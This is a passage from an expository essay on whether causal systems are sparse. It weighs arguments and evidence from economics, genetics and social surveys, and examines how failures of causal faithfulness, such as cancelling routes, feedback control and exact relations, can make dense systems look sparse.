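| P(accident given ice) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Backward order* | | |
| P(accident) | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| P(ice given accident) | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| P(frost given ice) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Every factor in the backward order changes. Both orders have two arrows, so preferring fewer arrows doesn't distinguish them, but preferring fewer changes favours the causal order. This is why several theorems about recovering causal variables assume sparse shifts. Some changes do leave a backward factor the same. If drivers fit better tyres and accidents on icy nights become rarer, P(frost | ice) stays at 0.80.

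This argument would establish shift sparsity. It has no bearing on the number of direct causes, since accidents could have fifty causes and gritting would still change only one mechanism.

It is weaker than it looks even as an argument for shift sparsity, because independence between mechanisms doesn't limit how many of them change. Suppose 20 mechanisms each independently have a 50% chance of changing. The chance that all 20 change is about one in a million, so the hypothesis as worded is almost always true, even though 10 mechanisms change on average.

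Later papers often use "sparse" this loosely. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes only that each mechanism has less than a 50% chance of differing between two settings. In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the hypothesis as a change in a strict subset of the mechanisms, which allows 19 out of 20 to change. Their real-world examples have two mechanisms each. In one, people's ways of life differ between cities, but lung cancer develops in the same way everywhere. In another, two similar populations face different local taxes. It is plausible that only one mechanism changes in these cases, but with two mechanisms there is no difference between "few" and "not all".

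*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) argues that because an action happens at a particular place and time, it can directly affect only a few high-level variables. Any other effects follow from changes in those variables. The paper also observes that people can often explain a change in a single sentence. This is poor evidence that few things changed, because one sentence can name a cause that changes many things. For example, "There was a pandemic" explains changes in how people worked, shopped, travelled and went to school.

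Shifts can also look less sparse than they are. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* distinguishes changes in the underlying mechanisms from changes in the ones we can observe. For example, if our records leave out frost, a run of cold winters changes the rates of both icy roads and burst pipes, although only the frequency of frost has changed.

### A few concepts at a time

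Locality gave little support for sparsity among abstract variables such as inflation, but *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) starts with those variables. A conscious thought combines only a few of the many things a mind represents at once, yet it can still be true or useful. For example, people may be able to predict that a pile of blocks will fall off a table, even though nobody could predict where each block will land. Bengio proposes training networks in which an attention mechanism selects a few elements from a large representation. Training would favour representations in which such small selections yield good predictions.

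*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* argues that the joint distribution of high-level concepts is a sparse factor graph. A factor graph has a node for each variable and a node for each factor, which is a constraint on the variables it connects. The paper's argument is that people express knowledge in sentences that each relate only a few concepts but can still make strong predictions, such as "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground." Constraints on a few concepts at a time must therefore capture much of how those concepts behave. The paper accepts that pixels, by contrast, don't have this sparsity, and notes that it is hard to predict one pixel's value from three others.

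If this argument works, it establishes edge sparsity among the variables people name. But it also makes the SAE penalty harder to defend. The L1 penalty's prior treats latents as independent, and the paper explicitly rejects that assumption for high-level variables, on the grounds that concepts such as "table" and "chair" have strong but few dependencies.

The step from short sentences to a sparse graph is also doubtful. A short sentence limits how many variables a factor connects, but not how many factors apply to one variable. For example, if there are 100 variables and a separate rule for every pair, each of the 4,950 rules mentions only two variables, but every variable is directly linked to the other 99. The paper notes that many verbal rules can apply to the same variable, and gives this as a reason to prefer factor graphs to ordinary causal graphs.

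Sentences may also be short for reasons unrelated to the world's structure. Speakers leave out whatever their listeners take for granted, such as that the ball isn't full of helium and that nobody is about to catch it. Working memory is also small, which would keep sentences short even if the world were densely connected. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* suggests that evolution may have enforced a sparse factor graph by limiting working memory. If so, the sparsity might be a property of human thought rather than of the world. The paper also restricts its claim to knowledge that people can put into words, and says that much of what brains know cannot be put into words.

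### Learning in a densely connected world

One possible argument for sparsity is based on the success of science. If everything depended directly on everything else, nobody could work out how anything behaves from a feasible number of observations. On this argument, the world can't be like that, because people have worked out a great deal. *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* relies on a version of this argument.

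Wigner made an earlier version of this argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960). Two rocks dropped together from the same height land together whether or not it is raining, and no matter who drops them. Wigner says that physics requires some phenomena to be independent of "all but a manageably small set of conditions". But he also says that finding such phenomena takes skill, and that Galileo's most important step was to restrict his observations to relatively heavy bodies. If Galileo had studied feathers on a windy day, he would have had to consider far more conditions. The success of physics therefore shows that some phenomena have few relevant causes, but not that most do.

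A commenter called Fernando made a more specific version of this argument under a 2013 blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thinks that effects in social science are never exactly zero. Fernando argued that in a dense world even randomised experiments would be uninformative, because they too assume that certain causal arrows are missing. A drug trial, for example, assumes that nothing about the patients affects who gets the drug, that the assignment affects recovery only through the drug, and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's recovery. With 100 patients there are 10,000 possible arrows from a patient's treatment to a patient's recovery, and the last assumption removes 9,900 of them. Fernando asked why, if we accept these zeros, we shouldn't accept others.

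I think experimenters create some of these zeros. They assign the drug by a coin toss so that nothing about the patients can affect who gets it. None of the three assumptions requires recovery to have few causes. Even if recovery depends on a thousand things besides the drug, randomisation balances them between the two groups on average, so the difference in recovery still estimates the drug's effect.

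Fernando also argued that many links will be so close to zero that we can treat them as zero. Ignoring one such link is often reasonable, but ignoring all of them may not be. Suppose an outcome is the sum of one strong cause and 1,000 weak ones, all independent and with equal variance, and each weak cause has a twentieth of the strong one's effect. Each weak cause then adds only 1/400 as much variance to the outcome as the strong one, so ignoring any one of them does little harm, but together they account for about 71% of the outcome's variance.

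Another commenter suggested that sparsity appeals to people for computational reasons, since it is hard to see how the world could work if every variable depended on every other one at every moment. Somebody replied that a person might respond to only a few inputs at a time, but to different ones in different situations. Suppose a driver attends to five cues out of 100 at any moment, and each cue matters on some occasion. A causal graph covering all occasions has 100 arrows into the driver's decision, although only five cues affect it at once. A limit on processing could therefore leave the graph dense while keeping few causes active at a time, which is closer to the assumption behind an SAE's sparsity penalty.

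## How sparse measured systems are

None of these arguments settles how many direct causes a typical variable has. Economists, geneticists and social scientists have relevant data, but their studies measure three different quantities, and a system can be sparse by one measure and dense by another.

The kitchen chain from the first section shows the difference. Altitude sets the air pressure, which affects the boiling point, then cooking time, then gas use and finally carbon dioxide.

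- *Direct causes* are the arrows, and the chain has five.
- The *total effect* of one variable on another is how much the second changes when someone intervenes on the first, whatever the route. Moving the kitchen uphill changes all five other quantities. Altogether, 15 pairs of variables have a non-zero total effect.
- *Predictive coefficients* are the weights in a formula that predicts one variable from others. Suppose we predict the carbon dioxide from the other five quantities. If we measure everything exactly, only gas use gets a non-zero weight. If every instrument is slightly inaccurate, all five improve the prediction and all five get a weight.

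Edge sparsity is a claim about direct causes, which are the hardest of the three to measure. Like the arguments in the last section, this evidence is relevant to penalties on connections, not to the SAE's penalty.

### Economic forecasts

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, asked how many predictors a good economic forecast needs. They model an outcome y as a weighted sum of k possible predictors plus noise:

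y = β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + ε

Their prior for the coefficients is a "spike and slab". Each βᵢ is exactly zero with probability 1 − q (the spike). Otherwise it comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ² (the slab), where σ² is the variance of the noise. The inclusion probability q controls sparsity, and γ² controls shrinkage. A small γ² pulls coefficients towards zero without setting them to zero.

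The two parameters matter because one can stop a large model from fitting noise either by dropping most of the predictors or by keeping them and shrinking their coefficients. A method that can only drop predictors will return a sparse model almost by construction. Giannone and colleagues allowed both dropping and shrinking, started with every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely, and estimated from the data how much of each to use. They applied the method to six well-known datasets.

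| Outcome | Possible predictors | Observations | Share of predictors the data favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | about 23% |
| Economic growth by country | 60 | 90 countries | all |
| Return on US shares over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | data barely informative |
| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | about 1.4 million | intermediate |
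| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | very few |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | all |

Only the murder data clearly favour a sparse model. In those data, the square of income enters the model 65% of the time, the next most common predictor about 10% of the time, and everything else much less often.

For industrial production, many different sets of predictors do about equally well, and no predictor is consistently left out. The data therefore don't identify 30 predictors that matter and 100 that don't, as the figure of 23% might suggest. Somewhat clearer patterns appeared when Giannone and colleagues looked only at models with a low q, so a researcher who assumed sparsity from the start would seem to find it. They call this an "illusion of sparsity". Small models also generally did worse at predicting data held back from the fitting, again except for murder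 rates.

To check that the method doesn't simply favour dense models, they ran it on artificial data with 100 predictors and 200 observations, in which 5, 10 or all 100 of the predictors mattered. When the predictors together explained 25% or 50% of the variance in the outcome, the estimates of q clustered around the true value. When the predictors explained only 5%, the estimates clustered near zero, making the system look sparser than it was.

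On the same data, the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients) was reasonably accurate only when few predictors mattered and they explained a lot. When all 100 predictors mattered, it vastly overstated the sparsity because the predictive power was spread over many small coefficients. The lasso set these to zero for the same reason that an L1 penalty switches off weak latents.

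The spike-and-slab method did give misleading results in one case, where a few predictors matter and each is closely correlated with many that don't. A combination of the irrelevant predictors can then stand in for the relevant ones, and the data may seem to favour a dense model. Much as in the kitchen with inaccurate instruments, an economy in which growth had five direct causes, all badly measured, could easily produce dense coefficients. The results are good evidence against sparse forecasting models in these datasets, but only weak evidence about the number of direct causes. Giannone and colleagues warn against interpreting the coefficients causally.

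### Control variables

Economists also assume sparsity when they estimate the effect of one variable, the treatment. They add other variables as controls to adjust for differences between places or people with more and less of the treatment that the treatment didn't cause. When there are hundreds of controls, many researchers use methods that assume a few of them account for nearly all of these differences. This is again an assumption about coefficients rather than causes, since a control can stand in for a cause that nobody measured.

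In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) re-examined three studies that relied on a sparsity assumption. They first varied choices that should not matter, such as the baseline category. Suppose a study controls for four regions, and the outcome is 5 units higher in the fourth than in the other three. A regression uses one region as the baseline and measures the others against it. Only one regional coefficient is non-zero if the baseline is the first region, but three are if it is the fourth. Ordinary least squares gives the same estimate of the treatment effect either way, but a method that penalizes non-zero coefficients may not.

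These choices moved the sparse estimates by two standard errors or more in some cases:

- One study estimated the effect of legal abortion on crime. Some of its 303 control columns were redundant, and there were about three trillion ways to choose which to drop. The estimated fall in violent crime, for each unit of the abortion rate, ranged from about 11% to 22% over a random selection of these choices.
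- Another study estimated how far wartime deaths among semi-skilled white soldiers opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, or more than three standard errors. Much of this came from the study's own rule for selecting controls. With a lasso-based rule, the range was about two-thirds of a standard error.
- The last study related voters' moral values to their support for Donald Trump. Changing the baseline categories moved its estimates by a third to a half of a standard error, and regrouping the categories moved them by more than 0.9.

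This instability shows that the assumption can't hold for every way of coding the controls, but it might still hold for one of them. Kolesár and colleagues therefore also tested the assumption directly. If a few controls are enough, the treatment effects estimated by the sparse method and ordinary least squares should differ only by chance, and leaving out the other controls should barely worsen the fit. They checked the fit separately for predicting the outcome and predicting the treatment.

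At least one of the three tests rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the studies. If each test wrongly rejects sparsity 5% of the time, chance would produce only about one such outcome. For five of the outcomes, every alternative coding tried failed at least one test.

The crime study uses largely the same data as the murder-rate example, the only case in which Giannone and colleagues found a sparse model. Three of the seven outcomes are crime rates, so the tests must have rejected sparsity for at least two of them. Both findings can be right. Murder may be the exception, or a few variables may be enough to predict murder while predicting abortion rates requires many.

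### Genes and height

A genome-wide association study examines many people's DNA at a great many positions and tests whether the variant at each position predicts a trait such as height. Geneticists once expected to find a handful of important places in the genome for each trait. A 1999 analysis of autism concluded that there must be at least 15, which seemed strikingly high at the time.

A large study of height found 697 places in the genome with statistically significant effects, but together they explained only 16% of the variation in height between people. In *An expanded view of complex traits*, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) reanalysed all the common variants with a model in which some effects are exactly zero and the rest are not, as in the spike-and-slab prior. They estimated that 62% of common variants are associated with height.

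Most of these associations are indirect. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant with no effect on height can still predict it if a neighbouring variant has one. Under some simplifying assumptions, about 3.8% of variants have an effect of their own. Boyle and colleagues drew on several lines of evidence to estimate that there are more than 100,000 such variants. The median variant is associated with a 0.14 mm difference in height, about a tenth of the median for significant variants. These tiny effects tended to have the same direction in a separate group of people, which wouldn't happen if they were noise.

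The effects of these 100,000 variants on height are total rather than direct, since a change in DNA has to work through genes, cells and tissues first. To explain why so many variants have an effect, Boyle and colleagues propose an "omnigenic" model, in which a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. Nearly every other gene active in the relevant cells affects it slightly, by changing the activity of the core genes through the cell's regulatory network. One definition they suggest for core genes is that once we know the variants and activity levels of all of them, the other genes no longer matter. This is the Markov condition, with the core genes as the direct causes.

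A few direct causes can produce many total effects. For example, suppose a core gene has four regulators, each of those has four regulators of its own, and so on for five levels, with no gene appearing twice. Each gene's activity is its own independent variation, with a variance of 1, plus half the activity of each of its regulators.

| Level | Genes | Effect of each on the core gene | Variance the level contributes |
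|---|---|---|---|
| Core gene itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct regulators | 4 | 1/2 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| Second level | 16 | 1/4 | 16 × 1/16 = 1 |
| Third level | 64 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Fourth level | 256 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Fifth level | 1,024 | 1/32 | 1 |

The network has 1,365 genes and only 0.15% of the arrows possible in a loop-free graph of that size. Yet every gene affects the core gene, and the 1,360 genes with no direct link to it account for two-thirds of its variance. That share depends on how strong the links are. If each gene passes on 30% of its activity instead of half, every gene still affects the core gene, but those 1,360 genes account for only about 13% of its variance.

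Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, developed the idea into a formal model. A rival explanation is that many traits result from several separate processes. Diabetes, for example, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin, so the genetic causes of all of these contribute to it. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* accepts that this happens but doubts that it is a sufficient explanation, because even a fairly simple trait such as blood urate level can depend on a huge number of variants.

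Association studies can't show that the core genes are few. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that some diseases may have no core genes, and that the overall activity of the genes may set the state of the cell. The direct causes would then be dense, but the association data could look much the same as they would with a few core genes.

### Switching genes off one at a time

Experiments that intervene on genes get closer to the regulatory network. A 2022 screen used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb thousands of genes, one in each cell, and measured the activity of other genes in nearly two million cells from a blood-related cell line. *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* (Aguirre, Spence and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 5,247 genes that the screen had both perturbed and measured. Only 41% of the perturbations had a detectable effect on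 the cell's gene activity. Perturbing the first gene affected the second in 3.1% of all ordered pairs. Although this is a small share, it means that the average gene responded to about 165 others.

These are also total effects. To learn about direct effects, Aguirre and colleagues simulated 1,920 networks of 2,000 genes each, with an average of 2, 4, 8 or 16 direct regulators per gene. They knocked out each simulated gene in turn and compared the distribution of effects over genes with that in the screen. The networks that matched best tended to have two or four regulators per gene.

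The simulations also show that few effects are direct. Knocking out a direct regulator changed its target's activity by more than about 0.7% in 77% of cases. Knocking out any other gene did so in only 21.5% of cases, but gene pairs without a direct link are so much more common that they accounted for 98.5% of all effects above that size.

This is probably the best evidence for edge sparsity in any of these fields, but the simulations gave every link a minimum strength, so they could not represent a gene with a few strong regulators and hundreds of very weak ones. The densest networks averaged only 16 regulators per gene. Aguirre and colleagues also assumed that the typical gene has few direct regulators, and even their best networks were statistically distinguishable from the real data. The simulations therefore show that a sparse network can roughly reproduce the screen, and that it does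 so better than a moderately dense one with equally strong links.

*Fluctuation structure predicts genome-wide perturbation outcomes* covers a wider range of cells, with 4,288 perturbations in nine cell types from 11 datasets. Its method predicts how a perturbation will change activity across the whole genome, using only how gene activities vary together in undisturbed cells. Removing the correlations between genes from the input made the predictions much worse. Genes evidently respond in a coordinated way, but the method predicts total effects, and both sparse and dense networks can produce coordinated responses.

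Other researchers try to calculate direct effects from total ones, as in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025). Suppose each unit of change in gene A changes B by 0.5 units, and each unit of change in B changes C by 0.5 units. A one-unit change in A should then change C by 0.25 units through B. If an experiment finds a total effect of 0.35, the other 0.10 must come by another route, such as a direct link. But an experiment might also find 0.27 when the true effect is 0.25. The calculation then yields a direct effect of 0.02 that doesn't exist, and with thousands of genes there are millions of chances for this to happen.

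One remedy is to assume that most direct effects are zero. Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, apply inverse sparse regression to 788 genes from the 2022 screen. In the resulting network, short paths connect most genes (a "small-world" structure), and a few genes have far more links than the rest. The pattern of links is informative, but their small number is not independent evidence of sparsity, because the method favours networks with few links.

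### Social surveys

Gelman bases his view that effects in social science are never exactly zero partly on surveys that ask people how many others they know of various kinds. Older people know more older people, and women know more women. The difference between old and young will not be exactly the same for men and women, because there is no reason it should be. Distance also matters, and its effect differs between New York and Los Angeles and across age groups.

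The claim that no effect is exactly zero is almost impossible to refute, because data can show only that an effect is small. Gelman also makes a more useful claim, that the effects he studies cover a continuous range of sizes. He says a sparse model could be an excellent approximation if there were a few large effects and many tiny ones. The economic forecasts mostly support this second claim, because a small group of predictors seldom stood apart from the others in the data.

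The psychologist Paul Meehl called these ubiquitous small correlations the "crud factor". In 1967 he reported on a survey of more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, with 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. Of the 990 pairs of variables, 91% had a statistically significant association. But in a sample that large, even a correlation of 0.01 is significant, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to how strong the associations were. Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens have since urged researchers to estimate how large such correlations are in their own field.

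Universal correlation is also compatible with a sparse causal graph. A single hidden cause with 45 arrows, one to each variable, would make all 990 pairs correlated. A commenter on Gelman's post similarly described nature's causal graph as "sparse but connected". Gelman's examples concern statistical dependence, so they don't rule out a sparse causal graph.

Another commenter compared the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared coefficients, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, on several text-classification and regression problems. The L1 penalty sometimes gave better predictions on new texts, but the squared penalty was often better. This is only an informal report, but it is the only evidence here that comes from language.

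### Comparing the fields

Sparsity is clearest where single causes have large effects. A change in one gene is often enough to cause a classic inherited disease. Gelman similarly expects chemistry to be sparser than social science, because a chemist can often identify the few compounds that make up a substance.

Schizophrenia shows that how sparse a system looks can depend on how small an effect we count. According to Boyle and colleagues, the rare genetic variants with large effects are concentrated in particular groups of genes, including those for synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The common variants, which have small effects, are spread over most of the genome. In their analysis, each group of genes contributed to the inherited risk of the disease roughly in proportion to its size, and the broad category of genes for proteins that bind other proteins contributed the most. We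 would conclude that schizophrenia has a few kinds of cause if we counted only the large effects, but thousands if we counted them all.

Some of the small effects are close to zero. DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing to the three diseases that Boyle and colleagues examined, so "omnigenic" does not quite mean every gene. A researcher could predict this kind of sparsity from knowledge of the tissue, without a sparsity penalty.

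In economics, most of the evidence favours many small coefficients over a few large ones, but some datasets are too small to distinguish the two. For example, 68 annual observations of the return on shares left the posterior for q close to its prior.

The number of direct regulators per gene also remains uncertain because an unmeasured cause shared by two genes can look like a link between them, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* tested a method that estimates what share of its inferred links are false. When the researchers compared the links with experiments that locate where proteins bind to DNA, the share of false links was higher than the method had reported. They attribute most of the excess to unmeasured causes. Such causes make a sparse network seem denser, whereas weak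 data and L1 penalties make a dense one seem sparser.

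## When causal faithfulness fails

A dense system can look sparse because the data are weak, which collecting more data fixes, or because effects cancel out, in which case more data may not help. Causal faithfulness is the assumption that such cancellation doesn't occur. Inferring that the sparsest graph that fits the data is the true one requires this assumption or something close to it.

### Two routes that cancel

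Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of a person who exercises to burn calories, gets hungrier, and eats the calories back. Let X₁ be exercise, X₂ food eaten and X₃ weight gained, each measured as a difference from its average, and suppose that

X₁ = noise

X₂ = 0.8X₁ + noise

X₃ = −0.4X₁ + 0.5X₂ + noise

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. An extra unit of exercise directly lowers weight gain by 0.4. It also adds 0.8 units of food, which raise weight gain by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two effects cancel, so exercise and weight gain are independent in the data, even though exercise is a direct cause of weight gain.

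A different set of equations produces exactly the same data:

X₁ = noise (variance 1)

X₃ = noise (variance 1.25)

X₂ = 0.8X₁ + 0.4X₃ + noise (variance 0.8)

This graph, X₁ → X₂ ← X₃, has two arrows instead of three, so a search for the fewest arrows selects it. It also gives a believable explanation, in which exercise and weight gain both make people eat more, and neither exercise nor food affects weight. The two graphs differ only in what they predict would happen under interventions.

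| Intervention | True graph | Graph with fewest arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Add a unit of exercise, hold food fixed | weight gain falls by 0.4 | no change in weight gain |
| Add a unit of food | weight gain rises by 0.5 | no change in weight gain |
| Add a unit of weight gain | no change in food | food rises by 0.4 |

The preference for sparsity has deleted one real cause and turned another into an effect.

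The PC algorithm, a widely used method for finding causal graphs, makes the same mistake. It removes the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or given some other variables, so here it removes the link between exercise and weight gain. Among people who eat the same amount, however, the two are correlated at about −0.3. Two independent causes of a common effect show the same pattern, so the algorithm points both remaining arrows at food.

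We can make this mistake only if we don't know the order of the variables. If we knew that exercise comes first, then food, then weight, we would only have to check whether exercise predicts weight gain once food is known, and it does. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) make this point about three-variable graphs in general in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*.

The error can't be detected from the data, because the wrong graph implies exactly the independences in the data. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, calls such failures "undetectable", a term taken from Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes. If one of the routes had an extra step, such as exercise causing hunger and hunger causing eating, no graph would match all the independences, and a careful researcher could at least tell that something was wrong.

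### How often effects nearly cancel

The standard defence of causal faithfulness is that exact cancellation almost never happens. In the example, the effects cancel only if the direct effect of exercise is exactly minus the product of the other two coefficients. If the three coefficients were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of this would be zero. Weinberger compares it to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board and hitting a particular line.

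Uhler and colleagues accept this but point out that researchers work with samples. A correlation of 0.01 is two standard errors from zero only with about 40,000 observations, so in a smaller sample it usually can't be told apart from zero. Zhang and Spirtes had therefore proposed a stronger condition, λ-strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation between two variables, with or without others held fixed, to exceed λ in absolute value unless the graph implies it is zero. The distributions that fail this condition do take up volume, and Uhler and colleagues worked out how much.

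They assumed linear effects, noise with variance 1, and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For three kinds of graph on p variables, they derived a lower bound on the share of coefficient settings that fail. A tree has only one route between any two variables. A ring is a chain with one extra arrow from its first variable to its last. In the bipartite graph, one variable affects p − 2 others, which all affect a final one. The last two columns give the bounds for λ = 0.01.

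| Graph | Lower bound on share that fail | Arrows if p = 10 | p = 10 | p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1) | 9 | 9% | 63% |
| Ring | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2) | 10 | 37% | over 99.99% |
| Bipartite | 1 − (1 − λ)^((p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1)) | 16 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The bound for trees comes from individual coefficients being close to zero, not from cancellation, because only one route connects any two variables. Each coefficient has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of zero, so the chance that none of the 99 arrows in a tree of 100 variables has a coefficient that close to zero is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%.

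Cancellation explains the other two rows. Closing a chain of ten variables into a ring adds only one arrow but 36 ways for two routes to cancel each other. The bipartite graph has 16 arrows and 1,016 such ways. This number roughly doubles with each added variable, so λ has to halve to keep the bound the same. The smallest detectable correlation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so each added variable requires about four times as much data.

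Near failures of faithfulness are more likely in dense graphs, for two reasons. A method that doesn't know the order of the variables has to check the correlation between every pair with every possible set of the others held fixed, which for ten variables comes to 11,520 checks. In a sparse graph, the missing arrows make many of these correlations exactly zero. In a dense graph, most of them should be non-zero, and any of those could happen to fall close to zero. Each correlation also adds up more routes between the two variables, so there are more ways for the routes to nearly cancel.

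Uhler and colleagues also generated 10,000 random graphs for each of several sizes and densities. With ten variables, each linked to two others on average, the graphs had only about ten of the 45 possible arrows. Nearly all of them still failed at λ = 0.1, about 90% failed at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001.

Uhler and colleagues tested whether only weak effects go missing, which would matter less, by repeating the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size. This helped a great deal for trees, somewhat for rings and hardly at all for bipartite graphs, where large effects cancel as readily as small ones.

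The results depend on how the coefficients are distributed. Uhler and colleagues note that more coefficients near zero would raise the failure rate, and more near −1 and 1 would lower it. The genetic and economic data in the last section suggest that small effects are common, so assuming a uniform distribution may well understate how often causal faithfulness fails.

A less demanding condition, k-triangle-faithfulness, applies only to sets of three variables that are all linked to one another. In each such triangle, the correlation between two variables must be at least k times the strength of the arrow between them. The rule covers only cases where the route through the third variable is open, so we hold that variable fixed if the other two both affect it and let it vary otherwise. A weak correlation is therefore allowed only where the arrow is weak. The exercise example violates the condition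 for every positive k, since the arrow has strength 0.4 and the correlation is zero. A tree always satisfies the condition because it has no triangles.

Wang (2023), in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*, looked for the largest k that 10,000 random ten-variable graphs would all satisfy, at densities from about half of the possible arrows up to all of them. The average was 0.000000165, so small that the condition requires almost nothing. This is a strict test, because the worst graph alone determines the value. But Wang also found that with k fixed at 0.1, failures became more common as arrows got stronger, up to a coefficient of about 0.5, and then became rarer, so the failures aren't limited to arrows too weak to matter.

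These results make it harder to learn from data whether the world has few direct causes. Independence is good evidence of a missing arrow when the graph is already sparse, but much weaker evidence when the graph is dense, because so many of the independences in a dense graph are really near-cancellations.

### Systems that hold a variable steady

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that many real systems don't get their coefficients at random, as we have assumed so far. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, just as faithfulness violations do among possible coefficients, yet people encounter them constantly because they don't draw numbers at random from the number line.

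Andersen's main example is a sea slug that lives in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes greatly with the tides. Two ion pumps in its muscle cells together keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. Salt in the water affects this balance in several ways, but over the range where the slugs live, the balance is independent of the water's saltiness. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died, so evolution has favoured the settings that the measure-zero argument treats as negligible.

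Policy can also make effects cancel. In an example from Daniel Steel, a city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster and have more fatal accidents. The city then hires just enough police to cancel the increase. Weinberger replies in the 2017 paper that such cases leave out the decision that coordinates the two effects. If the data include cities that improved their roads and didn't hire police, the effect of the roads is visible again. This is a good answer when the coordinating variable varies and can be measured, but it is harder to apply to slugs, since the ones with mismatched pumps are not around to be measured.

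A thermostat needs no matching of coefficients at all. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller, which in terms of a heated house works as follows:

rate of change of heating = gain × (setting − indoor temperature)

indoor temperature = heating + outside influences

This causal graph has a loop, since heating and indoor temperature affect each other. When the setting was held constant and the outside influences varied at random, the correlations were almost the reverse of the causal links.

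| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and indoor temperature | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Outside influences and indoor temperature | yes | 0.043 |
| Outside influences and heating | no, only through indoor temperature | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. Someone who drew arrows based on these correlations would therefore connect the weather to the heating and leave out indoor temperature, which is the only thing that connects them.

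The near-zero correlation between heating and indoor temperature follows from the first equation. Indoor temperature controls how fast the heating changes, and a smoothly varying quantity that stays within bounds has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change. For example, the tide passes each height once on the way up and once on the way down, so its height is uncorrelated with whether it is rising. The second correlation is tiny because the controller cancelled most of the effect of the outside influences, which varied 23 times as much as the indoor temperature.

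Someone with perfect instruments could still work out the causal structure by noticing that heating and outside influences always add up to the indoor temperature. But when Kennaway added slight noise to the measurement of the outside influences, the correlation between this sum and the indoor temperature dropped from 1 to 0.13. Changing the gain or extending the run would not restore the missing correlations.

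Weinberger (2023) agrees that regulated systems violate causal faithfulness but thinks this does less harm than it seems to. Opening a window cools a temperature-regulated room for a few minutes, so a graph of minute-to-minute changes needs an arrow from the window to the temperature, but a graph of daily averages can omit that arrow and still be right about those averages. Weinberger even suggests that such failures make causal claims about large systems possible, because they keep small disturbances from spreading to everything else.

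If so, regulation is a real source of edge sparsity among slow, coarse variables. But dense underlying machinery produces that sparsity, and researchers can't infer the machinery's structure from the coarse graph.

Effects can also disappear because they change direction. *When Dependence Disappears* describes a simplified ecosystem in which the number of predators affects prey growth in one direction while the ecosystem is collapsing and in the opposite direction while it is recovering. If the two phases last equally long, the average effect is close to zero. The article argues that this cancellation requires no fine-tuning, but that claim seems too strong. If the effects are equal and opposite but the phases split the time 60–40, the average effect is a fifth as large as the effect in either phase, and a moderately large sample would often reveal it. Such systems weaken many correlations,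 but they hide one completely only when the opposing effects nearly cancel.

### Exact relations and joint effects

Causal faithfulness also fails when one variable determines another exactly. Suppose altitude determines air pressure, and air pressure determines the boiling point of water, both without noise. Once we know the altitude, we know the other two values, so learning the air pressure adds no information about the boiling point. Air pressure and boiling point are therefore independent given altitude, even though one directly causes the other. If each of the three values can be worked out from any other, every pair is independent given the third. A method that deletes a link whenever it finds such an independence would delete all three links.

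Choosing the graph with the fewest arrows does better here, but it still can't identify the true graph. The true chain, altitude → pressure → boiling point, has two arrows. A graph in which altitude causes pressure and boiling point separately also has two, and both graphs fit the data.

Causal faithfulness fails in a neural network's ordinary forward pass because every activation is an exact function of the input. Given the input, all the activations are trivially independent, even when one causes another. Intervening on the activations can remove this problem, but observing the network more closely can't.

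Faithfulness can also fail when causes act jointly. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two fair coins land differently (the exclusive-or rule). The lamp is on half the time whether the first coin lands heads or tails, and the same is true of the second coin. The lamp is therefore independent of each coin alone, although the two together determine it. A linear regression would give both coins a coefficient of zero, with or without an L1 penalty.

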